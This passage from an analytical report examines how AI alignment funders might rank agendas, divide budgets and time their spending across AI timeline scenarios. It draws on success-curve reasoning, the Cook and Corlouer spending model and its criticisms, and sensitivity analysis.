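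People may also trust the results too readily. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and they may produce more evidence than anyone can check for hidden connections. If so, human theorists should start now on the four years of choosing and judging.

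### When more danger means less leverage

Greenblatt's other reason for working on early AI is that short timelines are riskier, and most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier worlds. He notes that this depends on his views about risk. There is more harm to prevent in a more dangerous world, but hardly anything helps if the danger is great enough.

An S-shaped success curve can represent both effects. Suppose humanity survives if alignment research is good enough by the deadline, and nobody knows how good it has to be. If hardly any plausible standard is within reach, a little more research rarely makes the difference, and the same is true if research already exceeds almost every plausible standard. It matters most in between. On the logistic curve, the usual curve of this shape, each unit of research adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the chance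 of survival. If one unit adds a small amount δ, then:

**increase in q ≈ δ × q × (1 − q)**

| Chance of survival | q(1 − q) | Gain from adding 0.1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 percentage points |

A pessimist might put the chance of survival at 10% if AI comes early and 50% if it comes late, while an optimist might put it at 50% and 90%. Both think late AI is safer, by the same amount in log-odds. But on the pessimist's estimates, research does 2.8 times as much good in the late scenario as in the early one, while on the optimist's estimates it does 2.8 times as much good in the early scenario. If someone put survival at 30% and 70%, research would do the same amount of good in both scenarios.

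The choice still depends on how likely early AI is. The pessimist should work on early AI only if its probability is above 74%, while the optimist needs only 26%. If "early" means within five years, then under Greenblatt's estimate of 50% the pessimist should work on late AI and the optimist on early AI. Under Ord's estimate of 20%, both should work on late AI.

Delaney lists the two halves of this argument under separate names. "Firefighting" means that if catastrophe is unlikely, most of the danger lies in unusually short timelines, so people should work on those. "Playing to your outs" means that if catastrophe is very likely, the worlds in which humanity survives probably have long timelines, so people should work on those. Firefighting weights each scenario by p(1 − q), its contribution to the danger, and playing to your outs weights it by pq, its contribution to survival. The success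 curve gives a weight of pq(1 − q). Firefighting is therefore a good approximation when survival is likely in every scenario, because q hardly varies, and playing to your outs is a good approximation when survival is unlikely in every scenario, because 1 − q hardly varies. Both can mislead people whose estimates fall between these extremes.

In card games, an out is a card that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* warns that people have to identify a real out before they can play to it. Even if a long timeline is more hopeful, a pessimist can't just assume it, and still has to multiply the value of research in that case by the probability of a long timeline.

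A funder should not maximise the log-odds themselves either. Suppose a gamble leads with equal probability to a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. Overall, it gives a 0.55% chance, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance. But the average of its log-odds corresponds to only about a 0.3% chance, so a funder who maximised log-odds would reject the gamble.

The curve is an assumption that nobody can test on repeated trials, and δ may differ between scenarios. If neglect makes a unit of work add three times as much to the log-odds when AI comes early, the pessimist's preference for working on late-AI scenarios disappears. That preference would remain at more extreme levels of risk. Someone who puts survival at 1% if AI comes early and 50% if it comes late should think research does 25 times as much good in the late scenario, before allowing for neglect.

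Another commenter on Ord's essay thought the community was hedging against early AI in the wrong way. The commenter argued that shorter timelines make it less likely that anyone will solve alignment in time, and so wanted relatively less alignment research and more work on delaying AI. On the success curve, a delay that made early AI as safe as late AI would raise the chance of survival by 40 percentage points for both the pessimist and the optimist. Within the early scenario, a research grant that added 0.01 to the log-odds would be worth as much as raising the chance of such a delay by 0.2 percentage points for the pessimist and 0.6 for the optimist. Delay is therefore easier to justify for people who think early AI would probably be fatal, provided they also think somebody can bring it about. The commenter acknowledged doubt about whether anyone can, and added that some research might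 still be the better choice if timelines are long.

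## How should a budget be divided and timed?

The funder at the start of this report had money for one grant, so ranking the two applications was enough. A funder with $100 million also has to decide how much to give each agenda, which a ranking doesn't determine.

If returns are constant, meaning the hundredth grant to an agenda does as much good as the first, the whole budget should go to the agenda with the highest expected value. In the three-agenda example, oversight was worth 5.9, interpretability 5.75 and theory 5.7, so oversight would get all $100 million despite leading by less than 3%. When the probability of the slowdown scenario rose from 10% to 20%, theory's value rose to 6.9, so theory would get the whole budget instead.

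Some problems have roughly constant returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where removing twice as much costs about twice as much. Returns to research usually aren't constant. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of a series on estimating returns, supported the logarithmic rule with data on drug approvals and the history of research.

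### Shares under logarithmic returns

Suppose an agenda with a budget of x does k × ln(x) of good, where k is larger for more valuable agendas. One more dollar then adds k/x. If a dollar did more good in one agenda than in another, the funder could gain by moving it, so at the best division k/x is the same for every agenda. Each budget is therefore proportional to its k. If the total budget is B:

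**x(a) = B × k(a) / Σ k**

When the payoff depends on the scenario, k is the expected payoff, the same probability-weighted sum as before. If each agenda helped in only one scenario, and all of them helped equally in their own scenarios, each agenda's share of the budget would equal the probability of its scenario.

The payoffs in the three-agenda table are the value of one more grant, k/x. We assume for now that all three agendas start with the same funding, which makes the payoffs proportional to k. The table below gives the best shares for oversight, interpretability and theory, in that order. In the middle row, output is proportional to x^0.9, so doubling an agenda's budget raises its output by 87%.

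| Returns | Slowdown scenario at 0.10 | Slowdown scenario at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Diminishing slowly | 40%, 31%, 29% | 9%, 28%, 63% |
| Logarithmic | 34%, 33%, 33% | 30%, 34%, 36% |

With logarithmic returns, the ranking reverses but the best division of the budget hardly changes. A funder who kept the old division would lose only as much value as a 0.4% budget cut would. With constant returns, a funder who stayed with oversight would lose 17% of the achievable value. How fast returns diminish can therefore matter more than the probability of a slowdown.

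The logarithm can't be right for very small budgets. It makes the first dollar to any agenda infinitely valuable, so every agenda with some expected payoff gets a share. But a theory group needs several people for several years, and a third of a small budget might pay for nothing useful. A small funder should usually pick one agenda, even if the field should support all three.

### One donor and the whole field

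That division is for someone who controls all the money, but a donor who controls 1% should look at where the other 99% goes. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* argues that donors should try to improve the combined portfolio of everyone's actions, even if that means giving nothing to the cause they think deserves the most money overall.

Suppose the field spends $80 million on oversight, $15 million on interpretability and $5 million on theory (invented figures), and that k is still 5.9, 5.75 and 5.7 respectively. Dividing k by the budget shows that an extra dollar for theory does about 15 times as much good as one for oversight. A donor with $1 million should give all of it to theory, even if oversight's k were ten times theory's. A donor with more money should start funding interpretability as well after giving about $10 million, and oversight after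 about $135 million in total.

The funder could easily count neglect twice here. If the funder had estimated 5.9, 5.75 and 5.7 as the values of one more grant in a field split 80, 15 and 5, those numbers would already reflect crowding. Three nearly equal marginal values would mean the existing split was about right, and dividing them by the budgets would send far too much money to theory.

Other funders may also adjust to what a donor gives. Suppose a large foundation wants theory to have a third of the total and tops up what others give to reach that share. If a small donor gives theory $1 million, the foundation can give theory less and spend the difference elsewhere. In effect, the donor has given to the foundation's whole portfolio. To change how the total is divided, the donor has to fund something the foundation wouldn't otherwise fund.

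Dividing a budget is partly a question of comparative advantage. Suppose one researcher could do 6 units of either oversight or theory, and another could do 5 of oversight or 1 of theory. The first is better at both, but if the field needs both kinds of work, the first should do theory and the second oversight. This gives 11 units, compared with 7 the other way round. Each person's best choice depends on what the other would do, which a table of average payoffs leaves out.

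Large funders often lack the staff to assess applications. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by someone at a large funder, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A small donor who already knows an applicant's work can make a grant that would take a large funder too long to assess. *we need unhobbled donors* recommends that individual donors act before a wave of new money arrives, by seeding neglected projects that the largest funders won't support.

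### Spend now or invest?

The influx of new money makes timing part of the decision. A funder can also invest this year's money and spend a larger sum later, if AI hasn't arrived by then.

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, built a small model in which donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research. Nobody knows when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive or how much research will be enough. If too little research has been done when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the donors get value from whatever money they have left.

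With a median AGI arrival date of about 2050, the model's recommended spending peaked at 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, it was 5% a year for the first decade, and with a median a century away, it was nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. In an earlier draft, where leftover money had no value, the recommended share was much larger, sometimes all of the capital. The low rates therefore depend on the assumption that money will still be useful after AGI.

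### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, October 2022) presents the most detailed model. In it, a single funder controls all the money for AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. Research includes trained researchers as well as technical knowledge. Leftover money has no value in the model.

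The model follows three stocks: money (M), research (R) and influence (I). Their rates of change depend on spending on research, x₁, and on influence, x₂:

**dM/dt = r × M − x₁ − x₂**

**dR/dt = x₁^η₁ × R^α₁ + λ₁ × R**

**dI/dt = c × x₂^η₂ × I^α₂ + λ₂ × I**

Unspent money grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The factor c is the influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. It was 0.6 in 2022 and eventually falls to 0.02 as more people compete to shape AI. (The appendix prints a minus sign before the last term of the influence equation, but with its negative value for λ₂ that would make influence grow by itself.) The other constants are guesses:

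| Constant | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| η, how output responds to spending | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| α, how the existing stock helps produce more | 0 | 0.3 |
| λ, change in the stock each year | −3% | −25% |

Doubling research spending produces only 23% more new research in a year, which is a strong reason to spread spending out. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, so money spent on it long before AGI is mostly wasted.

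The value of λ for research matters most to someone choosing between agendas. Cook and Corlouer guess that 1 to 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, which implies a loss of between 3 and 12% a year. Their 3% is at the low end of that range. After ten years, work that loses 3% a year keeps 74% of its value, and work that loses 12% keeps 30%. A funder would want to buy the more durable work early and the less durable work close to the deadline, but the model can't represent this choice because it has only one stock of research.

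Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

**S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The weight on research, γ, is 0.6. The constant ρ sets how well one stock can replace the other. At 1 the stocks are perfect substitutes, and at very negative values the scarcer one limits the outcome. Cook and Corlouer set ρ to 0.3 because they see the problem as mainly technical but don't think anyone can solve it without influencing developers.

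The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

**Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))**

This is the logistic curve from the previous section. The constants l and S₀ set how steep the curve is and how much preparedness gives an even chance. The funder then maximises:

**U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt**

Here p(t) is the timeline forecast, so the integral is the usual sum over scenarios, with each moment treated as a separate scenario. The discount rate, d, is 2% a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. At that rate, a success in 2100 counts 21% as much as one in 2022.

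A computer searches numerically for the best schedule and may not find it. Under the best schedule, the last dollar has the same value whether it is spent on research, spent on influence or saved. This extends the logarithmic rule's condition across time.

### How fast should the funder spend?

The three difficulty levels assume that the chance of success would have been 25% (easy), 10% (medium) or 4% (hard) if AGI had arrived in 2022. The curve is flatter at the harder levels. Each cell gives the average share of capital the funder should spend per year until 2030, followed by the gain over a fixed schedule of 2% on research and 2% on influence.

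| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%, gain 37.6% | 18%, gain 18.4% | 15%, gain 11.8% |
| Medium | 30%, gain 39.3% | 12%, gain 14.9% | 10%, gain 12.0% |
| Hard | 35%, gain 12.3% | 8%, gain 5.85% | 5%, gain 1.55% |

The text also gives 6.5% as the spending rate in the last cell. The gains are proportional, so a gain of 39.3% would turn a 20% chance of success into 28%.

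Spending was split about equally between research and influence in every case. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most about 3% of its capital a year and concluded that it should spend at least 5%.

When the problem is harder, the best spending rate is faster if AGI is probably eight years away (the first column) but slower if it is further off (the other two). The likely reason is the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, a little preparedness achieves almost nothing, so a funder with decades to spare does better to let the money grow until it can pay for a lot of preparedness. With only a few years left, there is no time for the money to grow.

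The case for very high spending rates weakens when the inputs are uncertain. In a later addition, Cook drew nearly all the inputs from probability distributions and looked for simple schedules that did well on average. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6% a year, barely above the 4% in the comparison schedule. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before and 6% after. These runs used few samples. They also allowed some spending just before AGI, which probably lowered the rates.

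A second model in the same publication supports fast spending less clearly. It assumes the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills and trust, and can convert it into direct work that soon goes out of date. If the median date for AGI is 2030, the funder should convert 5 to 10% of the stock a year, but if it is 2040 or 2050, no more than about 3%. The heaviest spending comes after the most likely arrival date, because the stock grows faster than the probability of AGI falls. One reader wondered whether that result was a reason to reject the model.

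### Saving for long timelines while expecting short ones

Under the main model, a funder who expects AGI early should usually not bet on it arriving late. The exception is when success is very unlikely today but would become much more likely after an amount of preparation that the funder could reach within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much. In the published example, the median date is 2030, the chance of success if AGI came immediately is 0.1%, and d is 0.5%.

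As an invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance that AGI comes early. Suppose also that spending the whole budget now adds 2 to the log-odds of success whenever AGI comes, while investing it adds 6 if AGI comes late and nothing if it comes early.

| Chance of success with no spending | Spend now | Save |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 45% | 36% |

In the first row, spending now only slightly raises a tiny chance of success. Nearly all the hope lies in the 30% of cases where the savings have time to grow, so saving is a way of "playing to your outs". Saving would still be better if early AGI were 95% likely. In the second row, spending now reaches the steep part of the curve, so saving is worse unless the chance of early AGI is below 60%.

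Conversely, a funder whose median estimate for AGI is 2050 should sometimes spend quickly in case it comes early. This makes sense if research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence is quickly becoming more expensive or going out of date, as it would if governments and large companies crowded into AI policy.

### Trammell's criticisms

Philip Trammell, an economist who had built earlier models of when philanthropists should spend, commented that the post's approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget, provided that AI developers and other outsiders don't react to the spending. A funder with only part of the budget is in a strategic game with the other funders, and such games soon become too hard to solve as the modeller adds detail. Trammell's own work treated the problem as a simple game and reached different conclusions.

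He also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. One concerned the "fire alarm", an optional feature in which funders learn that AGI is imminent and rush to spend some of their remaining money. The model raises spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so the alarm's effect on research output depends on the unit of money, which it shouldn't. For example, spending $1 billion a year produces 5.6 times as much research before the alarm as after it if spending is measured in millions of dollars (1,000^0.3 compared with 1,000^0.05), but the same amount if it is measured in billions, because 1 to any power is 1.

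Cook replied that this error doesn't affect the main results, because they assume no spending after an alarm, but he had not yet worked through the others. He later called the treatment of the alarm "subtly problematic" and said he had not recomputed the results with a corrected approach. The published finding that an alarm raises the chance of success by 36 to 56% therefore deserves little weight.

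Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of research that the funder doesn't pay for. The model can ignore this research if there is little of it, but if there is a great deal, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it leaves out research that makes a slowdown more likely. It has around 40 inputs, and Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

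### Timing since 2022

Several of those inputs were soon out of date. The $4 billion starting capital came from an estimate of $32.3 billion for the whole effective altruism community, of which Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up $17 billion. His company, FTX, collapsed the month after publication. In the model, halving the starting capital reduces the discounted chance of success by 31%.

Timelines have shortened too. In October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040, which was the model's middle case. By 2026, the median was November 2030, less than five years away. The shortest timeline Cook and Corlouer tested in 2022 had a median eight years away, so a typical forecast today is shorter than any in their table.

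Spending has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably over $1 billion in 2026. A 2026 list by Manifund, a charitable grants platform, puts several other funders at between $40 million and $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest funder in the field, but new donors may change that. Its chief executive said in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that donors enriched by Anthropic and OpenAI could give about $40 billion a year to all causes if both companies went public and the donors spent 10% of their assets annually.

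That prospect has reopened the argument about saving, though the estimates are rougher than in 2022. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from July 2026, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that large donors should keep most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They thought that investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and that AI workers would remove the need to hire and train people.

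A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund preferred 30 to 50%, as Carol N (2026) wrote on its behalf in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Spread evenly, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% of the current budget a year, and Manifund's is about 9 to 15%.

Carol N's main argument follows from logarithmic returns, under which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to everyone's total spending. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI shares will have grown too, and $10 billion may be only 1% of a trillion dollars a year. On this view, waiting is better only if the donor's money grows faster than everyone else's combined.

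MacAskill and Davidson's case depends on money having much higher returns once AI can do the work. Cook and Corlouer instead assumed that extra money would be nearly useless for research in the last months before AGI, because they expected panic and secrecy. That part of their model has the units error, so it can't settle the dispute. Cook guesses that money probably won't be useful after AGI and favours faster giving.

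The two sides may also have different goals for the money. Under the same post, Carol N suggested that saving makes more sense for someone like MacAskill, who thinks surviving futures vary enormously in value and so cares more about improving the future than preventing extinction. Better opportunities to improve the future may appear during the transition. Money for preventing an AI takeover has to be spent sooner, because any still invested when AI takes over achieves nothing.

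MacAskill worries that the argument for waiting could fail if learning to give well takes years of real-world experience that AI can't speed up. Forethought also considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, who can spend everything they have without running out of good projects. A billionaire who spent everything in one year would have to fund much worse projects.

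## How much do the answers change when the inputs change?

Most of the numbers in these models are guesses, and a different guess can change which agenda ranks first. A funder needs to know how easily that happens and how much good would be lost by acting on the old ranking. Some rankings reverse easily, but acting on the old one would still do almost as much good.

### The spread of the 2015 estimates

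Cotton-Barratt's first model multiplies three ratios to estimate that extra work on early AI is about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI. Cotton-Barratt published the individual answers for two of these ratios, and the range and median for the third.

| Ratio | Answers | Median | Result reverses below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
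| Relevance of current work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Total work, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 3.0 |

Multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which makes work on late AI about eight times as valuable as work on early AI. Multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, which makes work on early AI 153 times as valuable as work on late AI. These extremes combine different people's answers, and probably nobody believed either set.

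The last column shows how low each ratio would have to be to reverse the result if the other two stayed at their medians. Only one answer, the 1.4 for total work, is that low.

A simple simulation gives a better idea of the spread. It draws one answer at random for each ratio, multiplies the three, and repeats this a few thousand times. Relevance and total work have only 25 possible pairs of answers, so a reader can also check them by hand. With the probability ratio at its median, 19 of the 25 pairs favour early AI, and the middle half of the results runs from about 1.1 to 6.6. The number of pairs favouring early AI is 17 with the lowest probability ratio and 25 with the highest.

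The second model multiplies the probability ratio by the ratio of past work, which respondents estimated at 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. At the median probability ratio, only two of those five estimates favour early AI. Switching models therefore changes the likely answer more than replacing most of the individual estimates would. Both counts probably understate the uncertainty, because the respondents were a few colleagues at one institute who had discussed the probabilities before estimating them.

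### When a reversal is cheap

In the example with oversight, interpretability and theory, theory overtakes oversight when the probability of the slowdown scenario reaches 11.4%. Near that point, a funder who chose the wrong one would lose little. The loss would be only 3% of the achievable value for choosing theory at 10%, and only about 1% for choosing oversight at 12%. At 20%, a funder who chose oversight would lose 17%.

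Analysts of medical decisions have the same problem when they test whether changing an input would change the best treatment. Felli and Hazen (1998) argued in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* that the usual tests can greatly exaggerate how sensitive a decision is, because they measure only whether the choice changes, not how much the payoff changes. They proposed measuring sensitivity by the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning an input before deciding. It equals the chance that the information changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does.

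Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, applied this to a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was worth 108 weeks of survival, adjusted for quality of life. The original analysts had called the choice sensitive to five inputs, but learning any one of them was worth less than 1.2% of those 108 weeks. The most valuable input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which they had not flagged.

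The alignment funder can do the same calculation for a forecast that would settle whether the slowdown scenario has a probability of 5% or 20%. Suppose the funder now thinks each is equally likely. At the average of 12.5%, theory is narrowly the best choice, worth 6.0. If the forecast gives 20%, the funder keeps theory and gains nothing. If it gives 5%, the funder switches to oversight, which is then worth 6.0 while theory is worth 5.1, a gain of 0.9. The forecast is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 7.5% of what the funder would otherwise achieve. With constant returns and a budget of $100 million, the forecast would be worth up to about $7 million.

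### What is a better timeline worth?

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the spending model he had published with Corlouer to estimate the value of better timelines. He compared a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one from Metaculus (median 2039). He found the best spending schedule for each forecast, then calculated both schedules' chances of success, discounted for time, if each forecast was right.

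| | Short forecast is right | Medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Schedule for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 |

Cook writes in the summary that a funder who moves from near certainty in medium timelines to short ones, and changes the schedule to match, gains 40%, and that the opposite move gains 20%. In the detailed results, moving from medium to short timelines has the smaller gain, raising the chance of success by 20%, from 0.178 to 0.213. Moving from short to medium raises it by 35%, from 0.127 to 0.172. Cook probably swapped the two directions in the summary, because Cook goes on to say that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain from checking them. In a second version, where people build up skills and organisations before using them, the gains are 18% for moving to short timelines and 45% for moving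 to medium ones.

Smaller changes in the probability given to the short forecast matter much less. Cook found little or no gain when it changed by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when it moved from 40% to 60%.

A funder who thinks the two forecasts equally likely could raise the average chance of success by at most 10% by learning which is right. From the table's figures, following the schedule for medium timelines gives an average chance of 0.175, and always using the right forecast's schedule would raise this to 0.1925. A schedule designed for a mixture of the two forecasts would do at least as well as 0.175, so the gain could be smaller than 10%.

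The largest gains Cook found from improving forecasts were about as large as the gain from moving the community's actual spending to the best schedule. A funder that spends much more slowly than its own forecast implies might therefore do as much good by acting on that forecast as by improving it.

These percentages all depend on Cook's guesses for the other inputs, and they come from the model in which Trammell found serious mistakes. Cook expected smaller gains in a version that allowed for uncertainty about those inputs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that research funders invest in forecasting methods whatever their timelines. Cook's results support this mainly for funders who are very confident now but could still change their minds.

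### Which inputs matter most?

The next table changes one input at a time in the three-agenda example. The third column shows what a funder would lose by keeping all the money in oversight. The last column shows the loss, as an equivalent budget cut, for a funder who divided the money under logarithmic returns and kept the old shares.

| Change | New best agenda | Loss with everything in oversight | Loss with a divided budget |
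|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown scenario at 20% instead of 10% | Theory | 17% | 0.4% |
| All of theory's payoffs doubled | Theory | 48% | 6% |
| All of oversight's payoffs halved | Interpretability | 49% | 4% |
| Later futures valued on Forethought's estimates | Interpretability | 1–8% | 0.1% |

Conditional payoffs matter most in this example. Estimates of them can also be wrong by a larger factor, since a scenario the funder considers 35% likely can be at most about three times as likely as that, while a payoff estimate could be ten times too low.

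Information about theory's payoffs is also worth more than information about the slowdown's probability. Suppose the funder is unsure whether the slowdown scenario has a probability of 5% or 20%, and whether theory's payoffs are 50% lower or 50% higher than in the table, with all four combinations equally likely. Learning the probability is still worth 7.5%, but learning the payoffs is worth 24%. Learning both is worth 26%, so learning the probability adds very little once the funder knows the payoffs.

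The next input is the total future work by other people, which affects the payoffs. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule that a unit of work is worth 1/r, oversight's payoffs halve if others do twice as much work on it as the funder expected. The 2015 respondents also disagreed most about this input. Their highest answer was 21 times their lowest, compared with 10 times for the probability ratio and 6 times for relevance.

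I would put the shape of returns third, although it works differently from the others because it determines how much value is lost through every other mistake, as the last two columns of the table show. Cook and Corlouer gave a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.6 for the exponent relating research output to spending. Doubling the spending produces 7% more research if the exponent is 0.1 and 52% more if it is 0.6.

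Scenario probabilities rank fourth here, but they would matter more if the agendas' payoffs differed more sharply between scenarios. The value of the future ranks last. For that value, the table uses Forethought's rough estimates for 2027 (early AI), 2035 (AI in about ten years) and 2045 (AI in twenty years or more), and assumes a slowdown doesn't change it.

### A model whose answer reverses

A more detailed model also depends heavily on the shape of returns. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether an AI company should take the computing power for extra safety research from its customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. The model starts with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

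The answer depends on how much of the total computing power customers could use once capability research has finished. If they could use less than 63.5%, slowing capability research loses less value than taking computing power from customers now. Above 63.5%, taking it from customers now loses less value, because they would lose a lot from a delay. Gan mainly considers cases in which customers can use 45% or 95%.

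Some much-debated inputs hardly affect the threshold. It stays at 63.5% if the initial chance of catastrophe is 25% rather than 75%. It falls only to about 61% if the final stage of AI development lasts 9 or 36 months rather than 18.

The answers depend far more on how quickly customers get less out of extra services. The main version assumes the value of services rises with their square root. If it rises with the fourth root, the threshold is 240%, so slowing capability research gives up less value however much power customers could use. If value rises in proportion to services, the threshold is 36.5%, and taking power from customers gives up less value in both cases. Gan describes this input as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

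Capability research's initial share of computing power can also determine the answer. Above 64%, slowing that research is the cheaper source of computing power, however much customers could use. Below 42%, taking it from customers is cheaper in both cases. Estimates for real companies fall on both sides of 64%. OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use as well as research.

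A wrong answer sometimes does little harm. If customers can use only 45% of the computing power, the best plan Gan found that takes power only from them leaves a 51.0% chance of catastrophe, compared with 50.1% for the best plan that may also slow research. The difference grows to 8.5 percentage points if research starts with 65% of the computing power.

Gan also tested what a regulator would lose by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. Across ten possibilities for how productive and durable the research is, the loss was at most 0.28 percentage points. If safety research might also make models more capable, the worst loss was 5.9 points, when customers can use 95%. Finding out whether the research has this effect would remove that loss, but finding out whether it is unproductive would not reduce it. The ten possibilities left out some important uncertainties, such as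 how quickly returns to safety research diminish, so the small loss doesn't show that a fixed plan is safe in general.

### Why payoffs are hard to measure

Forecasts can be checked against what eventually happens, which is how Todd could score them. Payoffs are much harder to check. A payoff is the difference a grant makes to the risk of takeover in a particular scenario, and nobody can observe the same world with and without the grant. Most of the scenarios will also never happen, so their payoffs will never be tested even indirectly.

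Researchers can measure some parts of a payoff, such as whether a monitoring method catches deception in today's models, but they have to guess how much that reduces the risk of takeover and whether the method will work on later systems. Cook and Corlouer's 90% interval for how quickly research loses its value runs from 1% to 20% a year. After ten years, the research would keep 90% of its value at the 1% rate and 14% at the 20% rate.

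### Guesses that are wrong together

One person often guesses all of a model's inputs, so the guesses are likely to share the same bias. Cook, for example, supplied the values in the spending model, and the publication notes that Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them. Somebody who underrates theory will probably underrate it in every scenario, so the table doubles all of theory's payoffs together. If only the payoff for AI in twenty years or more were doubled, a funder who stayed with oversight would lose 27% rather than 48%.

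The 2015 answers show how much these connections can matter. If the five people rank in the same order on both questions, so that whoever gave the lowest answer for relevance also gave the lowest for total work, the results run from 0.15 to 20, a 130-fold range. If one order is reversed, so that the lowest answer for relevance goes with the highest for total work, they run from 0.9 to 4.4, a fivefold range. Both ranges use the median probability ratio. Cotton-Barratt listed the answers in order of size, so readers can't tell who gave which.

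A simulation that draws each input independently would miss the connections between inputs. A funder could preserve them by asking several people for a complete set of inputs and running each set through the model separately. This wouldn't remove a bias that all of those people share.

### How to test a model

The British government expects its analysts to do a basic version of these tests. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), HM Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, tells them to vary the key assumptions behind their preferred option and to calculate "switching values", another term for break-even values. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project with an initial cost of £2 million and a net benefit of £582,000. If equipment costs were 40% higher than forecast, the net benefit would fall to £432,000, so the project would still be worthwhile.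 The initial cost would have to rise by 29%, to £2.58 million, to eliminate the benefit.

An alignment funder can start in the same way, by changing one input at a time and noting where the best choice changes. It is important to test both higher and lower values. Cook and Corlouer found that the best spending rate rose whether research became easier or harder to divide among many people as the field grew. Someone who tested only one of these changes would have wrongly concluded that the other lowered the best rate.

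The next step is to vary all the inputs together while preserving the links between related guesses. HM Treasury suggests this method, called Monte Carlo analysis, for proposals with high costs and high risks. The funder should record the value of every agenda in each random draw of the inputs, then count how often the original choice is wrong and how much value it loses on average. Testing inputs together can change the conclusion considerably. When Cook did this, the best spending rate fell to 4 to 6% a year.

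The funder should then change the model's equations, because varying the inputs can't reveal a mistake in them. For similarly short timelines, the recommended spending rate was 5% a year in Dickens's model and 25 to 35% in Cook and Corlouer's. Much of that gap may come from Dickens's assumption that money is still useful after AGI.

Gan gives an example of how a model's form can produce a false gain. In one version of the computing model, customers return to their original 45% share when development finishes, even if they had more before. Under that assumption, the best two-stage plan almost stops capability research halfway through and gives customers 93% of the computing power. The chance of catastrophe appears to fall to 39%, compared with 51 or 52% in the other versions. Gan traces the extra gain to the assumption about customers' share after development, so it shouldn't count as a benefit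 of safety research.

The funder should report each break-even value with the input's plausible range and how much would be lost by being wrong about it. In the three-agenda example, the break-even value of 11.4% lies inside the published range of 5 to 20%, and choosing wrongly between oversight and theory within that range loses at most 17%. Underestimating theory's payoffs by half loses 48%, so the funder would probably learn more from examining those payoffs than from refining the forecast.

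## What can be done when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

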